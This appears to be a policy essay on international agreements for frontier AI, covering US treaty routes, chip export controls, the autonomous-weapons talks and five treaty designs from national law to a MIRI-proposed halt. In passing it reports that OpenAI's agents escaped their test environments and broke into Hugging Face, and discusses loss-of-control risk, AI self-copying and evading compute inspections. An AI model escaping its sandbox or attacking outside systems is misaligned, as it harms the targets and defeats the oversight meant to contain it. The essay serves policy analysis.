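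Britain takes over the presidency of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies in 2027. According to Borenstein and Peltz, its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be central to the discussions and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards for safe development. The G20 includes the United States and China, but its leaders decide by consensus and their declarations have no legal force. Britain could realistically hope for a political commitment on something narrow, such as which events count as an AI incident.

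Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the Security Council that governments start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's commitments. Many countries would join such a ban because it would require little new of them, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to make these weapons by any method. A new agreement would add more if it required governments to make developers test whether their models can help make such weapons and secure the models that can.

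### Getting an agreement through Washington

If all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48 and approved New START in 2010 by 71 to 26. In 2022 it approved the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol by 69 to 27. American manufacturers strongly supported the amendment because they had substitutes for HFCs to sell and would have lost export markets if the US had stayed out, since the amendment bans trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033. Barrett's argument about making participation advantageous therefore applies to senators as well as governments.

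A president has other routes, but the easier ones allow smaller promises.

| Route | Who must approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | New START, 2010 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | SALT I missile agreement, 1972 |
| Executive agreement under existing powers | The president | Minamata Convention on mercury, 2013 |
| Political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

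The second route creates the same international obligation as a treaty. It lowers the requirement in the Senate by only seven votes, because most bills need 60 votes to end debate there, and it adds a vote in the House of Representatives. The third route works when the government can already carry out its promise under American law. Barack Obama used it for the Minamata and Paris agreements. A president could use it to share incident reports that agencies are already allowed to collect, but not to give those agencies a new power over developers.

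The third route might not be available for an agreement on military AI. A 1961 law, as amended, requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that obliges the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers would probably argue over whether a frontier model counts as an armament.

### Chips as leverage

An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by limiting the sale of advanced chips to countries that stay out. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the total computing performance in Epoch's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened export controls on chipmaking machines in 2023.

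US export controls on chips could help bring China into an agreement only if the United States offered to relax them. If China expects the same controls either way, they give it no reason to join. Unlike a tariff cut, however, this concession could not be fully reversed, because China would keep the chips it had bought if it later broke the agreement. The United States could reduce this risk by allowing sales in stages, to data centres that inspectors visit.

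Washington can also use the controls to bargain for things other than safety. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, with no AI safety conditions. Every concession Washington makes for money or better trade terms leaves it less to offer in exchange for safety commitments. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earth metals that many industries need. The longer the controls last, the more reason Chinese companies have to develop their own chips, which will weaken the controls as a bargaining tool.

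Smaller countries don't have this bargaining power. An agreement could offer them something closer to the Montreal Protocol's fund, such as computing time, trained testers and access to models that help defend their networks. This would also address part of Pakistan's complaint.

### How restraint leaks

A country outside an agreement can undo its members' restraint by training the kind of model they have decided not to build. How long that takes depends partly on its access to chips. If Ho and colleagues are right that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, an outsider with a tenth of the members' computing power could build such a model about 15 months after the members could have. An outsider with a hundredth would need about 31 months, or more than seven years if the requirement falls only 1.9-fold a year. These estimates assume that the outsider learns new training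 methods as fast as everyone else and buys no more chips. An agreement among the countries with the most compute would therefore give its members time to improve safeguards or persuade others to join.

Open-weight models shorten the delay because once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in any country can run it and remove its safeguards, whatever their government has signed. A rule on publication therefore has to bind every country with a developer near the frontier. CFCs were easier to control because someone had to manufacture each new tonne.

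Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer catch up without the stronger model's weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use avoids this, but one that sells access to millions of customers can only make distillation harder.

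Restricting open models would also deprive outsiders of something they value. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company in the summer of 2026, his team couldn't use closed American models for defence because of their safeguards. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports. Governments that depend on open models will be reluctant to support a ban unless they can get an adequate replacement.

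### The autonomous weapons talks

Recent negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, tested how much states can achieve by consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text defining the weapons in September 2026. That month, more than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate binding rules, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute campaigns for a binding treaty.

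The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed during the week. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Supporters then offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and later without one. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. they had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

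Løvold writes for a group that wants binding rules, but other accounts report the same outcome. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). She has a point, since a binding protocol is still possible, but any party can block it in 2028, as Russia did in 2026.

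Like Russia, the United States opposed binding rules on AI weapons. It proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Britain wants global standards for developing AI safely, but apparently did not want binding ones for AI weapons.

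The convention's overall record is poor. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly unfair, because the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, though it bans no weapon.

Governments that cannot get a treaty through a body that requires consensus can take it to one that votes. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. But a vote cannot make countries join. Russia never signed the treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

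A consensus body for frontier AI would give a veto to Russia and to more than a hundred other states that have no leading developer. Voting would remove those vetoes, but it would not help much if the United States or China were outvoted, since either could keep building models outside the treaty. The negotiations therefore have to start with the countries whose participation the agreement needs.

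### An agreement of two or three states

Most leading developers of frontier models are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the frontier. It would avoid the Geneva problem, and weak statistical evidence suggests that treaties negotiated by small groups work better. The most useful third party might be a country that makes chips or chipmaking machines, because it could help stop outsiders from catching up. Taiwan is the obvious candidate, but few governments recognise it as a state and Beijing would not accept it as one in a treaty. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", which might offer a precedent.

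The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent for a small AI agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it alone and then opened it to everyone, and more than 100 states signed within months. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Fallout still dropped sharply, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which had caused most of it, had stopped. A small AI agreement would do similarly well against harms that grow with the number of powerful models in use, but less well against harm that a single model from a non-member country could cause.

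How much legitimacy the agreement lost would depend on what its founders asked of other countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons while the other members gave up the right to have any. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An agreement that let American and Chinese companies build frontier models but barred everyone else would provoke the same objection. It would also look like a cartel, particularly since, as Roytburg notes, the testing rules that OpenAI and Anthropic favour would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

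Resentment would have practical effects because Washington and Beijing would need other countries to share intelligence about hidden data centres, refuse to host forbidden training runs and control their own chip exports. An agreement that restrained only the two of them would place fewer demands on other countries and be easier to defend, but they would still be deciding for everyone else how much risk to accept. They could make that more acceptable by publishing the text and letting other states join on equal terms, though each new member with a vote would make the agreement harder to change.

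## Five designs for an agreement on frontier AI

How strict an agreement on frontier AI should be depends partly on how near and how severe the danger is, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and whether rival governments would keep their commitments. Nobody knows these facts yet, and researchers disagree about them. Most proposals fit one of five designs, each of which depends mainly on one belief about these facts. The scores below use the notation for obligation, precision and delegation, and describe each design as its supporters intend it to work.

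| Design | Score | Belief it most depends on |
|---|---|---|
| National law only | {-,-,-} between states | Rivals would break a treaty and get away with it |
| Political commitments and shared standards | {-,P,d} | The worst dangers are still years away |
| Narrow bans with common testing | {O,P,d} | Tests can find the few dangers that matter most |
| Conditional treaty | {O,p,D} | Institutes can recognise unacceptable risk in time |
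| Halt with compute caps | {O,P,D} | Superintelligence may come soon and could kill everyone |

### National law and no new global rules

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue against a treaty in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025). They agree that governments should talk to one another about AI safety, but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding limits on its own industry. In their view, American leadership in AI does much to keep the country and its allies safe, and a treaty would put that leadership at risk.

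McBride and Thierer's argument relies mostly on verification. Nuclear weapons need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, so inspectors can track those components. To check an AI agreement, a government would probably need deep access to its rival's models, training data and code, and McBride and Thierer think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant this. They add that states cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, so a treaty would restrain the countries that kept their word while the others caught up. They also doubt that governments could agree on what "safe" means, since people within a single country do not agree on it.

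The ban on biological weapons supports their view, although they do not discuss it. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed the ban and violated it.

Under this design, a government could still regulate its own developers as tightly as the EU does, and it could change those rules without other countries' approval. McBride and Thierer would not want regulation that strict, and they complain about the growing number of rules that American companies already face.

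The best objection is that national law cannot stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model and publishing it. Each government will also hesitate to regulate strictly if it expects foreign competitors to benefit. McBride and Thierer answer that if the other side secretly breaks a treaty, the foreign model will still exist and America will be weaker.

That answer depends on the belief that cheating would succeed. Iran, an illiberal state, kept to the central limits of the 2015 nuclear deal while inspectors visited daily. Inspectors can also count chips without reading anyone's code, so some AI rules would be much easier to check than McBride and Thierer suggest. Their view of the danger is also dated. In January 2025 they cited research that found AI was unlikely to create new biological or nuclear threats. About a year later, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer argue strongly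 that the biological risk from its models was low.

### Political commitments that harden later

Scholefield and colleagues review several other writers who want international rules but think binding ones are out of reach for now. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick point to rivalry between the great powers, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying a treaty. They expect governments to work through many overlapping bodies with different members. Declarations, non-binding agreements and shared norms would come first and could lead to firmer agreements later.

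The advantage of this design is that mistakes are easy to correct. If twenty governments adopted a common scale for rating AI incidents, they could revise it after the first fifty reports and put it into a treaty once the categories stopped changing. If they started with the treaty, they would have to guess the categories and then amend the treaty where they guessed wrong.

Standards can also have commercial force without being law. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would certify countries that meet international standards. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A government could ignore the standards without breaking any treaty, but its companies would lose customers in certified countries.

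José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas would introduce legal force sooner. They worry that a separate treaty for every AI problem would fragment international law, so they prefer one framework convention. Its duties could be exact where governments are willing and the technical questions are settled, and loose elsewhere. To keep the convention from staying vague, they would list the planned protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating each one. This design would begin at about {O,-,d}.

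The record of company promises is the main argument against starting with non-binding commitments. Duties to publish frameworks and report accidents did become law, but the leading American developers loosened their promises to stop, and no law has replaced them. Supporters can reply that any later treaty will need agreed tests and definitions, so work on them is useful whatever happens next. That is a good defence of the early steps, but it gives no reason to think that the duty to stop will become binding.

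The design therefore needs time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI might amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*). If he is right, governments may have time for only one round of standards before they need something stronger.

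### A few binding bans with common testing

On 23 September, Amodei spoke at the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He described two main dangers: people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons, and models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them. He thinks both are serious enough that the Council should address them rather than leave them to economic or technology ministries.

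He wanted to begin with narrow agreements because every country could support them. Even rival governments have no interest in helping terrorists start a plague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, addressed the same meeting. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for Bengio's call for licensing, Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

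| Speaker | Limits | Tests and standards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Ways for states to assess models and verify commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter to global security |
| Altman | Companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Fast, accurate reporting; secure channels for sharing threats |
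| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism |

Altman's international requests mostly fit the softer design, since governments could set up standards and reporting channels without a treaty. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he argued that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that competing countries have cooperated before over powerful new technologies. His limit on building unsafe systems is demanding, but he addressed it to companies.

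Bengio went further and asked for licences, which would require a developer to get permission in advance, so a government would not have to catch a dangerous model after release. He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The pauses of autumn 2026 partly support him. They show that a leading company can stop for some weeks, but stopping for years while rivals continue is much harder.

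He was thinking of the summer's incidents, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. The company's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would not cover such an attack, because nobody chose to launch it. Amodei's common tests for loss of control are meant to address this second danger.

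In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a broader version of the design. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. The organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI copy itself without human approval. By early December 2026, governments had made no such agreement.

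A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons restrains governments, which know whether they are obeying it, while a ban on self-copying restrains developers, who may not know what their model will do until they test it. Rules like the second need common tests, and a body that checks them, before anyone can enforce them. If the treaty includes exact tests and a body monitors them, the design reaches {O,P,d}.

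*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls proposals for an agreement of this kind "disconnected from reality". The existing bioweapons ban has 189 parties but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A new promise not to make the same weapons with AI would be just as hard to check.

The best reply is that common testing would give inspectors something to inspect. Biological weapons inspectors would have to search thousands of laboratories, any of which might have a legitimate reason to grow bacteria. AI testers could start with the few dozen most capable models and check whether they help a novice make a weapon. Amodei's proposals on testing and verification therefore matter more than the ban.

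Testing would protect much better against terrorists than against governments, because a state that wants a biological weapon can train its own model without declaring it. Testing would also work only if the drafters listed the right dangers and the tests detected them before release.

### A treaty that pauses development when risk is too high

After reviewing others' drafts, Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless designated institutes find the risk unacceptable. Its main attraction is that people who disagree about the danger could sign the same text. Optimists would expect models to pass and the treaty to impose little beyond the audits, while pessimists would expect some models to fail and would want the resulting pause.

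**Trigger.** A model comes under the treaty when its training exceeds a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would have national AI safety institutes set the threshold, and the institutes could revise it and add other measures. The rule would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Unlike several earlier drafts, it makes no exception for an international laboratory. Crossing the threshold starts a series of audits but does not by itself stop anything. Public testers examine the model during development, with access to some or all of its internal workings, and accredited private firms can check the developer's security and risk management.

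**Decision-maker.** An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and judge the risk. But an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. If American officials alone judged American models, for example, no third party would have any authority and the design would lose its D. Including foreign testers on each team, or having the whole network vote, would restore it.

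**Consequence.** If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the governments must make sure that development pauses. The proposed provisions include no penalty for a government that refuses and no procedure for ending a pause.

The wording also leaves unclear what happens after an inconclusive test. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies if they "determine" that it does. An inconclusive test would support neither conclusion. Such tests are likely to be common, and negotiators would have to settle which of the two phrases decides whether the duty to pause applies.

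The hardest objection is that nobody knows how to measure the risk. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate how often this will happen from long experience with pumps, valves and operators. Nobody has comparable data on how often a frontier model will escape human control, so an institute under pressure from its own government could call almost any risk acceptable.

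Scholefield and colleagues suggest asking developers for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. The institute could then look for flaws in the argument rather than calculate the risk from scratch. In the short term, a safety case can rest on tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Britain's institute has helped publish a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. But the argument fails once models have the ability, as Anthropic's trouble with biological tests suggests. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted. The methods for showing either are much less mature, so the treaty would be hardest to apply to the models that pose the most risk.

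### A halt with compute caps and inspections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, considers it too dangerous to judge models one at a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a draft treaty that would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

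They argue that current methods cannot reliably give an AI the goals its developers want, and that nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and there would be no second attempt. They think even a 10% chance of this should justify a halt, because governments already impose strict safety rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. The halt would have to be global. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would need perhaps two years if only the United States and China stopped.

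The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test for. It therefore presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This approach resembles that of the chemical weapons treaty, which attaches exact lists to a general ban.

**The cap** would bar anyone from training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or from using more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Existing models could keep running, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The cap was already low in 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about four times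 as many operations.

**Monitoring.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups. The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, because better methods reduce the number of chips a forbidden model needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given model falls threefold a year. Without the research ban, the 16-chip limit would therefore have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years, and consumer computers would eventually need monitoring.

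**Enforcement.** The United States and China would initially make up the whole Executive Council. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, so delegation would be high for every other country and much lower for those two. The Council could demand more monitoring, require a violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize, or bomb AI facilities, including those of countries that never joined, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

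**Exit.** A party could leave on a year's notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to disable its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or place them under control approved by the Council. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The right to leave would therefore be worth much less than in an ordinary arms control treaty.

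Some critics worry that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology ever built. A more serious objection is that a halt could give the lead to whoever breaks it. To use invented numbers, suppose that the current race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a secret project that built superintelligence in haste, with few safeguards, would have a 30% chance of causing one. The overall risk falls to 6% if the halt leaves a 20% chance that such a project succeeds, but rises to 15% if it leaves a 50% chance. So even someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger has to believe that verification works to support a halt.

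Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. At the speed their draft assumes, roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip, 1,000 hidden chips would pass its 10^24 cap in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. A cheat could therefore break the rule quickly without coming close to the largest training runs. Inspectors would have some time to find the site, provided the research ban kept training from becoming much more efficient.

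Inspectors would also need access. A short-notice inspection requires the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having each country gather its own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learns. A refusal would also be a warning sign. But the next step might be to attack a nuclear power, which would be far too dangerous a response to a dispute over a data centre.

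The legal basis for such attacks is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues answer that states would consider using force regardless of the treaty's terms, and that open rules make misuse less likely. That may be true among the parties, but they cannot waive the rights of countries that have not joined.

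Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if adopted when they wrote it, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it.

### Where the designs overlap

Reporting serious incidents has the widest support. Amodei, Altman and Bengio all asked for it. Scholefield and colleagues want it within countries before any treaty, because the public may accept stronger rules only after seeing concrete harm. MIRI would introduce its treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. McBride and Thierer do not propose incident reports, but they call dialogue wise, and exchanging reports would not limit what any American company can build.

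There is also some agreement that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that Amodei wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose "unacceptable risks". The conditional treaty uses almost the same standard. But Amodei would have a national government use this power before deployment, whereas Scholefield and colleagues would involve foreign institutes and act during development. The difference matters most for a model that a company never releases and uses only to build its next one.

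The two most opposed designs share several premises. McBride and Thierer, like MIRI's researchers, think that rivals will not trust one another's word and that a limit only cautious countries obey would fail. Both also think that dangerous or advanced AI may soon need fewer resources. McBride and Thierer conclude that the United States should stay ahead, while MIRI's researchers conclude that governments should impose a halt before monitoring becomes impossible. They disagree mainly about what happens to whoever wins the race.

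Governments could test some of the beliefs behind these designs at little cost. The United States and China could exchange incident reports, and each could check whether the other left out incidents it already knew about from its own intelligence. A government could have one team hide 1,000 chips in its own territory and another try to find them. No safe experiment can show whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so negotiators will probably have to write an agreement that people can accept without settling that question.
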